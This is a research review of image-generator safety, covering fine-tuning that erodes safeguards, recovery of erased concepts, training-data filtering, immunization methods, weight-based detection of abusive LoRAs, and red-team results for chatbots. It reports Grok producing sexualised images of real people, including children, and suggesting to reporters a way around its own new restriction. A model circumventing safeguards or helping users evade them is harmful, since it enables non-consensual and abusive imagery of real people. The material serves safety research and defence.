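Fine-tuning is a particular problem for open-weight models because it can undo even the safeguards that users can't switch off. The operator of a hosted model that offers fine-tuning can inspect the training images and keep its filters running, but anyone who has a model's files can train it on any images they like. Many people fine-tune models for ordinary reasons, such as teaching them a drawing style, so safeguards have to withstand this kind of training as well as deliberate attempts to remove them.

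### Harmless fine-tuning

Friedrich and colleagues tested the effect of fine-tuning on harmless pictures, using the seven models they had trained on collections with different shares of unsafe pictures. They fine-tuned each model on Alchemist, a set of about 3,100 attractive, captioned pictures that their four safety classifiers had all rated as safe. Then they measured the harmful output rate again with their mostly adversarial prompts.

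| Original training pictures | Unsafe share | Before fine-tuning | After | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.8 million | 0% | 16.6% | 25.3% | 8.7 |
| 7.9 million | 1.2% | 20.6% | 26.6% | 6.0 |
| 8.2 million | 5% | 25.5% | 29.9% | 4.4 |
| 8.6 million | 9.6% | 26.4% | 32.2% | 5.8 |
| 1 million | 1.2% | 21.5% | 29.3% | 7.8 |
| 100,000 | 1.2% | 23.5% | 33.1% | 9.6 |
| 1 million | 9.6% | 26.2% | 30.2% | 4.0 |

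Every model became less safe after fine-tuning. Among the four trained on roughly 8 million images, the cleanest worsened the most, by 8.7 points, compared with 4.4 to 6.0 for the others. The model trained on only 100,000 images worsened more than any of these four.

Before fine-tuning, removing the unsafe pictures that made up 1.2% of the training data lowered the harmful output rate by 4.0 points. After fine-tuning, the difference was 1.3 points, which is about the margin of error for two sets of 10,000 pictures. More of the benefit survives when the original data is badly contaminated. The gap between the models trained on 0% and 9.6% unsafe pictures narrowed only from 9.8 points to 6.9.

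Image damage from heavy fine-tuning probably doesn't explain much of the rise in harmful output. The fine-tuning ran for an unusually long 20,000 steps, so each model went through each training picture about 1,600 times. When the team later repeated the experiment on different hardware, that much training damaged one model's output so badly that the judge mistook the flaws for harmful content. Such damage may also have inflated the original results. But when the team cut the training to 1,000 steps, the clean model's harmful output rate still rose from 15.8% to 24.5% on a subset of the prompts.

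The shorter run also included a model with SafeCLIP, the safety-trained text encoder. Its rate doubled from 9.2% to 18.6%, but was still about six points lower than that of the model with the ordinary encoder, so most of SafeCLIP's advantage remained.

Alchemist contains no harmful content, so Friedrich and colleagues suspect that the models simply became better at generating images. This may also explain the rise across the 17 published models. If so, the fine-tuning did not remove any safeguards.

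The experiment covers only models whose safety came from filtered data or a safer encoder, so it doesn't show how harmless fine-tuning affects preference training or concept erasure. The comparison of SDXL with its community variant Juggernaut-XL also suggested a rise in sexual content, but it used too few pictures for the result to be clear.

### Bringing back an erased concept

An erased concept can return quickly when someone deliberately retrains a model. Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *GIFT* with a harmless concept, the style of Van Gogh. They fine-tuned a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 from which the erasure method ESD had removed the style, using pictures in that style. By step 100, the model had recovered the style and could apply it to new subjects, such as a cat. The team concluded that retraining an erased model was essentially no harder than fine-tuning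 the ordinary one.

They found the same pattern with explicit content, which the ESD model also recovered quickly. Both experiments used pictures of the erased concept, so they don't show whether the concept would return after fine-tuning on unrelated pictures.

Concept erasure is applied to a model already trained on the concept, so some information about the concept may remain in the weights. It should be harder to make a model generate the concept through fine-tuning if the model was never trained on it. The next study tested how much harder it is.

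### Filtering children out of the training data

Removing known CSAM from the training data isn't enough if the data still contains both children and adult sexual content, because an image generator may combine the two. Child-safety organisations have recommended removing pictures of children from any dataset that includes sexual material, and *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (December 2025) examines whether that works.

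The researchers tried more than 20 automatic ways of finding pictures of children. The best found 94% of them in a labelled sample but also flagged 35% of the pictures without children. The researchers then applied this method to two public collections, one of 2.3 million pictures and one of 34.3 million. It removed about 27% of each, but an estimated 9,800 pictures of children remained in the smaller collection and about 519,000 in the larger one.

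Next, the team trained generators from scratch on the filtered and unfiltered versions, using the design of Stable Diffusion 1.x. They could not lawfully or ethically test for CSAM, so they tested for a harmless stand-in, a child wearing glasses. Like CSAM, it combines a child with a second concept that the model can learn from pictures of adults. Human raters judged whether each generated picture showed a child wearing glasses.

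The study measures safety by how long an attacker needs. Suppose that adapting the model takes time $t_1$, that making and checking one picture takes $t_2$, and that the attacker needs $Q$ pictures for a 95% chance of success. The model resists that attacker if

$$t_1 + t_2 Q \ge t_{\max},$$

where $t_{\max}$ is a limit that the developer chooses, such as 20 years. A developer can protect a hosted model by making $Q$ very large. For an open-weight model, the researchers argue that $t_1$ has to be large too, so that adapting the model takes about as much effort as training a new one.

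The filtered models fell far short of this standard. Without any fine-tuning, 12 pictures from the model trained on the smaller collection, or 9 from the model trained on the larger one, gave a 95% chance that at least one would show a child wearing glasses. If the tries are independent, the success rate per picture was about 23% for the first model and about 30% for the second. After brief fine-tuning, the first filtered model needed only one more picture than its unfiltered counterpart to reach the same 95% chance, and the second needed no more than its counterpart.

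Raters judged the children in the filtered models' images to be seven or eight years older than those in the unfiltered models' images. After fine-tuning, the gap was about three years. Filtering made no significant difference when the team trained the models to depict particular people, but that test used very few pictures and only five raters.

Since the filter had missed thousands of pictures, the team also simulated a perfect one. They used Sprigatito, a Pokémon character released in November 2022, after Stable Diffusion 1.4 was trained, so the training data could not have included it. The original model could not draw the character from its name or from detailed descriptions. After fine-tuning on a small set of pictures, it drew Sprigatito wearing glasses in 87 of 100 attempts.

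The study concludes that filtering out children gives limited protection to hosted models and none to open-weight ones. The Sprigatito test is strong evidence that a missing concept can be added, but a cartoon character has one fixed appearance and is probably easier to learn than a broad category of real people. The glasses test is also limited because its pictures mostly show faces. The researchers acknowledge that CSAM is more complex, so a model's ability to produce the test pictures may not match its ability to produce CSAM.

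Filtering also had unwanted side effects. One filtered model was worse at drawing playgrounds, probably because most of the playground pictures in its training data had included children. Both filtered models drew mothers as older women.

### Is a small obstacle worth having?

*Video Deepfake Abuse* recommends filtering even though fine-tuning can undo it. It argues that obstacles reduce harm even when they can't prevent it, because many people won't make the effort to get around them. Its evidence includes the small number of explicit variants of Stable Diffusion 2.x.

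The next model in the series, SDXL, fits this account. On Civitai, its ratio of explicit variants to others was 0.69, higher than for Stable Diffusion 1.x or 2.x. The paper infers that Stability AI had resumed training on explicit pictures, but the company's technical report on SDXL doesn't describe how it handled them. SDXL was also a better and more popular model, which would have attracted people who make variants of every kind.

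The two papers conflict less than they seem to, because they cover different groups of people. The child-filtering study assumes highly motivated offenders who already break the law and may share tools and costs. *Video Deepfake Abuse* also covers the much larger number of people who use whatever is easy to find. A filter could deter many of them even if it did nothing to stop a determined offender.

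If only a few determined users will retrain a model to remove its safeguards, the value of those safeguards depends on how easily these users can share the result. Once a popular website hosts one retrained model, nobody else has to remove the safeguards themselves.

### Methods built to resist retraining

Some researchers try to change a model's weights so that later fine-tuning on harmful pictures fails, which they call immunization. *Video Deepfake Abuse* cites one such method, GIFT, as resisting up to 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on explicit content. Abdalla and colleagues were testing GIFT when they retrained the ESD model.

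GIFT alternates between two kinds of training. One is ordinary training on safe pictures, which preserves the model's normal abilities. The other uses harmful pictures and minimises

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left\lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_m, c_m, t) - \epsilon \right\rVert^2 + \beta \sum_{j} \mathrm{MSE}\left(z^{(j)}, n^{(j)}\right).$$

In the first term, $x_m$ is a harmful picture with noise $\epsilon$ added at step $t$, and $c_m$ is its caption. The minus sign reverses normal training, so the network gets worse at predicting the noise in harmful pictures.

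That would spoil the final output, but the network's inner layers could still hold information about the concept that further training could quickly recover. To address this, the second term pushes the response of each layer $j$ to a harmful picture, $z^{(j)}$, towards random noise, $n^{(j)}$, with the same average and spread. $\beta$ sets the weight of the second term relative to the first.

Abdalla and colleagues tested the immunization method GIFT on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 26 objects, 10 artistic styles and pornography. For the pornography test, they split 40 pictures between immunizing the model and attacking it, and checked the results after 500, 1,000 and 2,500 steps. The immunized model produced noise or failed pictures when prompted for explicit content, but it could still learn a harmless concept. An earlier method, IMMA, also blocked the explicit content but badly damaged the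 model's ability to learn anything else.

The team didn't test beyond 2,500 steps, so the resistance may have lasted longer. The test was also easy in some respects. A model that trains for thousands of steps on a few dozen pictures tends to memorise them, while a real attacker could use far more. The paper illustrates the result with sample images and gives no harmful output rate in its discussion of the test, so it's hard to compare GIFT with the safeguards in earlier sections.

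In the tests on art, the immunized model could not produce anything like a Van Gogh until about step 600 of fine-tuning. After that it began to copy its training pictures but still failed to paint the subject in the prompt. Copying would matter much more with a real person's photograph than with a painting, although the team didn't test that. They also immunized each model against only one concept, and they warn that more sophisticated ways of adapting a model could defeat the method.

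*Patronus* (2025) applies a similar idea to both the denoising network and the decoder, training them to give an empty output for unsafe images. Further training is meant to make that behaviour hard to reverse. Protecting the decoder as well seems sensible because an attacker then has two parts to repair, but they could presumably swap in a compatible decoder from elsewhere.

Developers have published little that would show whether any of this works on current models. *Video Deepfake Abuse* examined the documentation of ten popular open-weight video generators. The developers of only two had reported testing for explicit content, one of them only in an email to the researchers, and none had reported a test after fine-tuning. Black Forest Labs' tests of FLUX.2 also covered only the released weights.

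### Testing for pictures that are illegal to make

For most kinds of harm, a tester could fine-tune a model, generate pictures and count the harmful ones. Doing this for CSAM would be a crime in the United States and many other countries, as WebWire's *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content* (2026), a press release about research at MIT, explains. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI and child safety, adds that current techniques for recovering a model's training pictures have the same problem because they require prompting for illegal content. Even looking for illegal models to study may expose researchers to legal risk.

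One way around this is to test with stand-ins, such as a child wearing glasses. These tests can show whether a safeguard works in principle, but not whether a particular uploaded file was made for abuse.

The method in *Evaluation without Generation*, which the MIT press release publicised in July 2026, examines a LoRA file without making a picture. The researchers attach the LoRA to its base model, feed in random noise without a prompt, and record the activity in an inner layer at each denoising step. They never decode the result into an image. If $H^{(t)}(\nu_j)$ is the activity at step $t$ for noise sample $\nu_j$, the LoRA's fingerprint is the average over all $T$ steps and $m$ samples:

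$$\Phi = \frac{1}{mT} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \sum_{t=1}^{T} H^{(t)}(\nu_j).$$

The idea is that training on one kind of picture changes how the network handles any input, even pure noise. A simple classifier then learns to tell harmful LoRAs from harmless ones by these changes.

The team first trained 1,000 LoRAs on ordinary pictures and 1,000 on adult pornography, using 1,024 noise samples for each fingerprint. They varied the training settings at random so that the classifier could not rely on them. An alternative method that used only the raw weights sometimes scored higher, but the researchers found that it was partly detecting which collection the training pictures came from, and this would be of little use against someone with a different collection.

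They also tested LoRAs from public websites and real CSAM LoRAs, which they accessed through authorised organisations. According to WebWire, the method identified the CSAM LoRAs with 100% accuracy. This is encouraging, particularly because the test used real examples, but a website would also need to know the false alarm rate precisely. If it received 100,000 new LoRAs, of which 100 were illegal, a tool that caught all 100 but had a 1% false alarm rate would also flag 999 harmless ones.

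The method detects only LoRAs trained directly on the harmful material. It isn't designed to catch harmful abilities that come from merging several models or combining LoRAs that seem harmless separately.

Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, avoid running the model at all. They work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. A LoRA adds a table of numbers, $\Delta W$, to a layer of the network. In the simplest case, this table has the form

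$$\Delta W = \gamma \, w a^{\top},$$

where $a$ determines which inputs activate the change, $w$ is what the LoRA then adds to the picture, and $\gamma$ is its strength. Standard linear algebra can recover the direction of $w$ without knowing the other two. So if someone changes the strength or the word that activates the LoRA, the fingerprint should stay much the same.

The team used the apparent age of faces as its stand-in and trained 300 LoRAs on synthetic faces of children, youths or adults. A classifier distinguished the three groups of LoRAs with an AUC of 0.993. It made no confident mistakes on 627 LoRAs of birds, textures and other unrelated subjects, so the true rate of such mistakes is probably below about 0.5%. It also did fairly well on LoRAs built to conceal what they had learned, with an AUC of 0.83 overall and 0.96 for children.

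But a LoRA that draws children is usually harmless, and might be for picture books or family portraits. The researchers showed that the detector can identify such LoRAs, but they never tested a model that combined children with sexual content, so their result doesn't establish that the combination is detectable. They also found two moderately effective ways to evade the detector, and withheld the details.

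On the age test, this method slightly outperformed the MIT method, which scored 0.967. On a broader test with seven kinds of subject, the MIT method did better, scoring 0.986 to this method's 0.976. Using both raised the score to at least 0.993, so a website could reasonably run the cheaper check on every upload and the other on anything suspicious.

Such checks are needed because uploaders can write whatever they like in a LoRA's description. Africa and colleagues also found detailed training records for only 21% of the 63,288 image LoRAs they collected from a large hosting site.

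The fingerprints might also help in court. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* explains that investigators may need evidence that someone specialised a model for CSAM before they can treat the model as illegal. Known CSAM in its training data would be such evidence, and a reliable test of the weights could be too.

In November 2025 the British government proposed a change to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let it authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations to test whether models can produce child sexual abuse material. Authorised testers could measure failures directly instead of inferring them from proxies such as glasses or faces. They could also fine-tune a model before its release to find out how much of its protection survives. Testing would still expose people to terrible images, which is a good reason to screen models by their weights first.

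### What people share

*Video Deepfake Abuse* investigated which open-weight video generators people use for explicit content. The researchers searched Civitai, an archive of its content and several Reddit forums for ten model families with more than 10,000 monthly downloads, and counted the results for each. Alibaba's Wan 2.x accounted for 41% of the ordinary models and 62% of the explicit ones on Civitai and the archive. On Reddit, its shares were 16% and 40%.

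The counts suggest that a few base models support most of this activity, so the choices of a few developers matter a great deal. But the counts don't measure abuse. Most explicit videos may show invented people or consenting adults, and the paper assumes that a model's popularity for explicit content in general reflects its use for NCII. Wan 2.x accounted for nearly the same share of ordinary videos on Civitai (91%) as of explicit ones (94%).

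In May 2026 the researchers also searched Civitai and Hugging Face, the largest general site for sharing AI models, for terms associated with abusive imagery and found more than 29,000 models. Several of the terms are common words with innocent uses, so this is an upper estimate of how many abusive models those searches could uncover.

Websites can remove models, but the files often reappear elsewhere. Civitai banned models designed to depict real people in May 2025, after new regulations and pressure from payment companies. 404 Media, a technology news site, called this a "major blow" to the makers of non-consensual pornography. Users then organised to save more than 5,000 of the banned models and upload them to Hugging Face, whose rules forbid sexual content made without consent. Some stayed there for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them.

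The ban still had some use, because Civitai is by far the most popular place to find such models, and people who would have come across them there now had to look elsewhere. But a ban on one site works much better if the others enforce theirs.

In July 2026, AI Forensics, a European non-profit, published an investigation of Hugging Face's image-editing tools. It found that seven of nine tools generated non-consensual deepfakes. Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, describes them as top image tools that would undress a woman in response to a plain request. Moon (2026), in *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*, reported the finding as a "majority" of the site's models. However, the site hosts three million models, according to ABC Color's *Hugging Face bajo la lupa* (2026), and nobody has tested more than a tiny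 fraction of them.

The nine tools were among the most used, so they reflect what visitors encounter better than a random sample of obscure files would. They can't be used to estimate what share of all the site's models would do the same.

Other figures from the investigation are harder to interpret. Stan reports that only 3% had any moderation, which must refer to a larger group than the nine tools, since 3% of nine is less than one. *73 % des requêtes sont à caractère sexuel*, an article on the French site Developpez.com, reports that 73% of requests were sexual. That figure can't be applied to Hugging Face as a whole without knowing which requests the investigators counted.

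Loupia (2026) reported in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* that France's High Commissioner for Children, Sarah El Haïry, referred the findings to the European Commission, the French media regulator Arcom, and Pharos, the police service for reporting illegal online content. The tools were Hugging Face Spaces, applications that people can use on the site without downloading a model, so visitors can't remove any filters the applications have.

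## What changes when an image generator is built into a chatbot?

A chatbot puts a language model between the user and the image generator. That model can refuse a harmful request before the generator produces an image, but it can also help fulfil one. The chatbot also keeps track of the conversation, accepts photographs for editing and reaches far more people. In tests from 2026, leading chatbots produced harmful images more often than harmful text. A photo-editing feature in the chatbot Grok led to millions of sexualised images in under two weeks.

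### Between the request and the picture

In a common design, the user writes only to the language model, which reads the message together with the earlier conversation and any uploaded pictures. The language model then either answers in words or writes its own image prompt, which the program sends to the generator. The operator can still put filters around this process, as OpenAI does.

Developers teach the language model to refuse partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare answers to harmful requests and prefer refusals over answers that help, and training then makes refusals more likely. This gives the model a tendency to refuse rather than a fixed rule, so it may refuse one wording of a request and accept another that means the same thing.

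Suppose that the language model refuses a share $q$ of harmful requests, that a share $h$ of the others lead to a harmful picture, and that the output filter catches a share $R$ of those pictures. The share of harmful requests that succeed is then

$$r = (1 - q) \times h \times (1 - R).$$

If $q$ is 50%, $h$ is 40% and $R$ is 90%, then 2% of harmful requests succeed. Without the language model's refusals, 4% would. The benefit of these refusals is probably smaller in practice, because the language model tends to refuse the most blatant requests, and the filter would have caught many of the resulting images anyway.

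The language model can also rewrite a request, and OpenAI's thinking mode often turned a harmful request into a harmless picture by doing so. But rewriting can also make a harmful picture worse. The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, asked chatbots for fake evidence of election fraud. Lawrence Norden, who leads its work on elections, told Hendrix (2026), in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, that the tools often added convincing details nobody had requested, such as government seals and real officials.

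Remembering earlier messages helps the chatbot recognise a harmful purpose. If a user has said they want to humiliate a classmate, the chatbot can decline a later request that would look ordinary on its own. But a conversation also lets the user turn a picture into a harmful one through small changes that each look harmless.

Photo editing matters most for non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). Depicting a private person with a text-only generator normally requires a LoRA trained on pictures of that person, while an editor needs only one photograph. Open-weight models such as Qwen-Image-2.1 can also edit photographs, but a chatbot makes editing available to people who would never install a model.

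People who run an open-weight generator at home can type prompts straight into it, with no language model to refuse them. Some newer open-weight models combine the language model and the generator in one network, so users can't separate them. Any tendency to refuse prompts in these models would have to be in the weights and survive fine-tuning.

### Harmless inputs that make a harmful picture

Most safety tests give an image generator a single written prompt. *UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) also tested photo editing, combining two pictures, and conversations in which the model changes a picture over several turns. It covered 15 models, most of which can both read and generate images. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 were hosted, and the other 13 were open-weight.

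The team wanted inputs that look harmless separately. For example, a chatbot could combine a photograph of a school with a photograph of a fire to produce a false news picture. To build such cases, they first listed "unsafe triggers", the smallest details that would make a picture break the rules. Gemini 2.5 Pro placed each trigger in an everyday scene, which became the target, and then split the target into inputs for each kind of task. People then removed poor cases.

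Each of the 781 targets for pictures had four versions: a written prompt, an edit, a combination of pictures and a conversation. Each of the 1,226 targets for written answers had three versions, for a total of $781 \times 4 + 1{,}226 \times 3 = 6{,}802$ cases. Because the four picture tasks share the same targets, differences between them should come mainly from the way the user asks.

The table shows the attack success rate, which here means the share of cases that led to a harmful result. The last column covers written answers to written prompts. A dash means the team didn't test the model on that task.

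| Model | Written prompt | Photo editing | Combined pictures | Several turns | Written answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.4% | 29.0% | 34.8% | 31.3% | 6.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 44.0% | 51.6% | 43.5% | 53.9% | 36.4% |
| Qwen-Image | 73.1% | 57.4% | – | 53.9% | – |
| BAGEL | 66.8% | 55.0% | – | 60.2% | 54.5% |
| OmniGen2 | 55.8% | 44.9% | 26.1% | 17.4% | 44.3% |
| UniWorld-V1 | 59.6% | 45.5% | 28.5% | 36.0% | 49.8% |

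GPT-5 produced harmful output most often when combining pictures, and Gemini when changing a picture over several turns. With 781 cases per task, the margin of error is about three percentage points, so both increases over written prompts are probably real, but GPT-5's small rise for photo editing may not be. Gemini's rate for combined pictures was no higher than for written prompts, although the paper describes this task as riskier for both hosted models.

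The open-weight models in the table show the opposite pattern, each failing most often on plain written prompts. OmniGen2's failure rate fell from 55.8% to 17.4% in conversations, probably because it couldn't carry out four instructions in a row, not because it detected the harm. On combined pictures, both hosted models had higher failure rates than all three open-weight models that could do the task. This accidental protection may disappear as open-weight models improve at editing.

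The severity scores suggest that GPT-5 had more trouble with combined pictures because it recognised fewer harmful requests when the danger lay in the combination. The judges gave 0 for a refusal, 1 for a harmless result, and 2 or 3 for a harmful one. For written prompts, GPT-5 averaged 0.78. The 26.4% of cases that were harmful contribute at least $2 \times 0.264 \approx 0.53$ to that average, which leaves at most 0.25 for harmless pictures. At most about 25% of cases were therefore harmless pictures, and GPT-5 must have refused at least 48%. For combined pictures, the average was 1.27, and a similar calculation shows that it refused at most 43%. Both calculations assume that the attack success rate also counts refusals as harmless.

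Refusals in the study came either from the model, which explained in words that it would not help, or from the surrounding system, which returned an error or nothing. When users asked GPT-5 for text, most refusals came from the model. When they asked for a picture, every refusal in GPT-5 and Gemini came from the system. In these products, training the language model to refuse seems to have done little to prevent harmful pictures, and most of the protection seems to have come from separate filters.

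Both hosted models also had lower rates for text than for pictures. GPT-5's rates were 5.5% to 12.7% on the three text tasks and 26.4% to 34.8% for pictures. The comparison isn't exact, because the text tasks had different targets and covered different kinds of harm. The Gemini rates also came from different models, Gemini 2.5 Pro for text and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image for pictures. But the gap for GPT-5 is too large to dismiss for those reasons.

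The team asked each model whether the pictures it had made were unsafe and compared its answers with the judges' verdicts. Most of the leading models agreed with the judges only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. An operator would therefore be unwise to rely on a model to check its own pictures.

Three vision-language models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5-nano and Qwen2.5-VL) judged the results. On a sample, their average scores correlated closely with those of three human annotators (0.962). All three judges come from families that were also in the test, so they might have scored models from their own families too leniently. The judges' scores agree strongly with one another, which makes a large bias less likely.

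Lee and colleagues also argue that better models are less safe. One example is the open-weight model Show-o and its successor, Show-o2, which uses a different language model. The attack success rate for written answers rose from 15.5% in Show-o to 54.1% in Show-o2, but the rate for pictures from written prompts rose only from 60.6% to 65.8%. The paper reports a correlation of 0.53 between drawing ability and harmful pictures, but this comes from only four models and could easily be due to chance. The rise that Friedrich and colleagues found across 17 generators is better evidence for the same idea.

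### Grok and FLUX.1 in 2024

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, and is available on the social network X. In August 2024, xAI gave it an image generator from Black Forest Labs. xAI wrote in its announcement that "we are experimenting with their Flux.1 model", as quoted in heise online's *xAI releases Grok-2 with controversial image generation*.

Black Forest Labs published the weights of two versions of FLUX.1, dev and schnell, and offered the strongest, pro, only as a hosted model. The announcement doesn't say which version Grok used. By early December 2024 it was FLUX 1.1 Pro, according to Tom's Guide's *xAI launches and then pulls Aurora image generator in Grok*. That version is also hosted only, so xAI was probably using the pro line from the start. In any case, users reached the generator through Grok and could not alter it, so the weak safeguards were the companies'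 choice.

NPR's *X's chatbot can now generate AI images* describes what reporters could make with Grok's image generator in its first week, when it was available to paying users. Grok produced pictures that looked like security footage of people stuffing ballots into drop boxes, a common false claim about the 2020 election, and drew Kamala Harris and Donald Trump holding guns. ChatGPT refused the same ballot prompt, saying that the picture could promote election fraud.

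Grok had some limits, but they followed no clear pattern. It declined to draw a Ku Klux Klan member with a gun but drew a Nazi and a member of the Proud Boys, a far-right group. Axios' *Musk's Grok bot generates AI images with few limits* collects similar results from other outlets. The Guardian obtained pictures of Harris, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Taylor Swift in lingerie, while Business Insider found that Grok would not draw people robbing a bank or breaking into the Capitol.

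The limits also changed within days. Users posted nude pictures on a Wednesday that NPR could not reproduce on Thursday, and by Friday Grok had stopped drawing people with guns. NPR got around the new rule by slightly changing the wording, and Grok suggested another way around it. The changes show how quickly an operator can tighten a hosted model for everybody. The tests show what Grok would draw that week, but they give no harmful output rate because the reporters didn't count failures.

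In December 2024, Grok switched to Aurora, an image generator that PetaPixel's *Elon Musk’s X Rolls Out ‘Photorealistic’ AI Image Generator to All Users* (2024) describes as built internally and free to everyone on X. Tom's Guide initially wondered whether Aurora was a heavily modified FLUX. That seems unlikely, because xAI calls Aurora "autoregressive", meaning that it builds a picture piece by piece, which FLUX does not do. Aurora had as few safeguards as the rest of Grok, according to heise online's *xAI integrates new image generator Aurora into Grok*. xAI's post on the model said that Aurora could also take pictures as input and that editing would come to X soon.

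### The photo-editing feature of December 2025

On 29 December 2025, X introduced a feature that let users edit pictures on the site by giving Grok a short written instruction. A report carried by SpaceDaily attributes the feature to xAI. The exact model version is unclear, but Grok had been using xAI's generators for a year by then, and FLUX wasn't involved. What followed therefore shows the effect of weak safeguards on a hosted service and isn't evidence about open-weight models.

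On 31 December, Musk shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini. In *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted the images that Grok's account on X published before and after Musk's posts. It published 311,762 in the nine days before and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after, about 14 times as many. Many users asked Grok to undress women and children in real photographs, and it posted the results publicly.

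X restricted the feature twice. On 8 or 9 January 2026 (reports differ, perhaps because of time zones), it limited image creation through Grok's account to paying users, and the number of images fell sharply. On 14 January it said nobody could use that account to put real people in revealing clothes. Grok then ignored most requests to put people in bikinis but still put them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

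Neither restriction covered Grok's own app and website, where people could still make sexual pictures in private. According to Indicator, the Internet Watch Foundation found that people had used the app to generate sexual imagery of children aged 11 to 13. An operator that offers one generator through several products has to protect each of them.

The size and openness of X made the harm worse. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual videos of real people, held 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023, according to Conger and colleagues. Images are easier to make than videos, so the totals aren't directly comparable. Visitors had to look for that forum, while Grok often posted its pictures as replies where the person in the photograph and their followers could see them.

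### How many of the images were sexualised?

Three groups estimated the share. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, took a random sample of Grok's images. The Decoder reported its counts in *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Conger and colleagues used a much larger set of posts. *Grok Unleashed*, a report for AI Forensics (Bouchaud, 2026), covered an earlier week, mostly before the surge.

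| | CCDH | The New York Times | AI Forensics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 29 December to 8 January | 31 December to 8 January | 25 December to 1 January |
| Images examined | 20,000 | 525,000 | 20,000 |
| What they counted | Sexualised images of anyone | Sexualised images of women | People in minimal clothing |
| Share | 65% | At least 41% | 53% |
| Estimated total | 3.0 million of 4.6 million | 1.8 million of 4.4 million | None |

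CCDH classified 12,995 of the 20,000 images in its sample (65.0%) as sexualised and applied that share to all the images Grok had posted. For a random sample of this size, the sampling error is less than one percentage point, or about 30,000 images either way.

Mistakes in classifying the images could matter much more. CCDH used an AI tool to sort them and reports an F1 score of 95%, which doesn't show whether the tool missed more images than it wrongly flagged. If all its mistakes were misses, the true share would be about 72%, and if they were all false alarms, about 59%. The total could therefore be anywhere from 2.7 million to 3.3 million, even with a perfectly random sample.

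The estimate for children rests on much less data. CCDH found 101 sexualised images that appeared to show children, which is 0.5% of the sample and gives about 23,000 in total. A count of 101 has a 95% margin of error of roughly

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{101} \approx 20,$$

so sampling error alone gives a range of about 81 to 121 images, or 19,000 to 28,000 across the whole period. This range leaves out errors in judging age. If a tool wrongly flagged just one image in 1,000, it would add 20 false cases to a sample of this size.

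AI Forensics found fewer such images. Google's Gemini classified 2% of the 20,000 images in AI Forensics' sample as showing someone aged 18 or younger. Bouchaud reviewed those and found 30 images of girls or young women in minimal clothing, or 0.15% of the full sample. That is less than a third of CCDH's share, but the figure covers a different period and only one kind of sexualised image. It would also miss any child whom Gemini classified as an adult. Both samples contain images of children that no service should have produced, though the total is uncertain.

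### Why 3 million and 1.8 million can both be right

Most obviously, the Times counted only women, while CCDH counted men, women and children. In Bouchaud's data, women made up 81% of the people in minimal clothing. If the same was true of CCDH's sample, about 2.4 million of its 3 million images would show women. The longer period explains very little, since it added only about 0.2 million images of any kind.

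The remaining gap of about 0.6 million probably comes from differences in definitions and classifiers. CCDH's definition, quoted in Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, includes any photorealistic picture of a person in underwear, swimwear or similar clothing. The Times used one AI model to detect women in pictures and another to classify pictures as sexual or not, then checked a selection by hand. It calls its estimate conservative.

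The Times article links to OpenAI's moderation guide, so the second model was probably OpenAI's moderation tool. In the CERTH study, that tool rarely raised false alarms for sexual content but missed most of it, which would produce a conservative count like the one the Times describes. However, the Times may have used a lower cut-off, and its pictures were different from the study's.

Bouchaud's figures imply a share close to the Times's estimate of at least 41%. If 53% of the images showed people in minimal clothing and 81% of these people were women, then about 43% of all the images showed women in minimal clothing. The two periods studied barely overlap, so the agreement could be partly luck, but it makes it less likely that either figure is badly wrong.

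Copyleaks, a company that detects AI-generated material, found roughly one non-consensual sexualised image per minute on 31 December, according to Indicator. CCDH's total works out at about 190 sexualised images per minute. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Copyleaks counted only images that it had observed on one day near the start of the surge and that it considered non-consensual.

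### What the counts leave out

Neither CCDH nor the Times could tell how many of the people pictured had consented, and some users had asked for pictures of themselves. As Engadget points out, CCDH didn't look at the prompts, so its total includes both altered photographs of real people and pictures of invented ones.

Bouchaud also examined the requests, using about 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok. At least a quarter asked for an image. About 95% of the posts were replies, and in 97.5% of those, the person writing to Grok had not written the original post. These figures show how easily one user could ask Grok to alter a picture somebody else had posted, but they don't measure consent either, because many of the posts were ordinary questions. Gemini recognised public figures in only 6% of the images, which suggests that most of the real people shown were ordinary users or minor celebrities.

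The counts also leave out requests that Grok refused, because a refusal produces no image, so readers cannot infer its refusal rate from them. If 65% of its images were sexualised and it refused nothing, then 65% of requests were sexual. If it refused half of all sexual requests and no others, the same images would mean that about 79% of requests were sexual.

We can't compare CCDH's 65% with a rate from red-teaming, where every request is meant to be harmful, because a share of real use depends on what people ask for as well as on the model. If a million people had asked Grok for landscapes that week, the 65% would have fallen by about 12 percentage points, although the model and the number of sexualised images would have stayed the same. Data from real use are better for measuring how much harm a service causes, and red-teaming for comparing safeguards.

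The methods for judging whether an image is harmful also differ. Many of Grok's images showed a woman in a bikini, and a nudity detector that counts only exposed genitals would pass nearly all of them. As with other non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), the finished picture doesn't show whether she agreed. A chatbot has more evidence because it also has the original photograph and the instruction to change it. OpenAI's Images 2.5 checks these together.

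### The response from X and from governments

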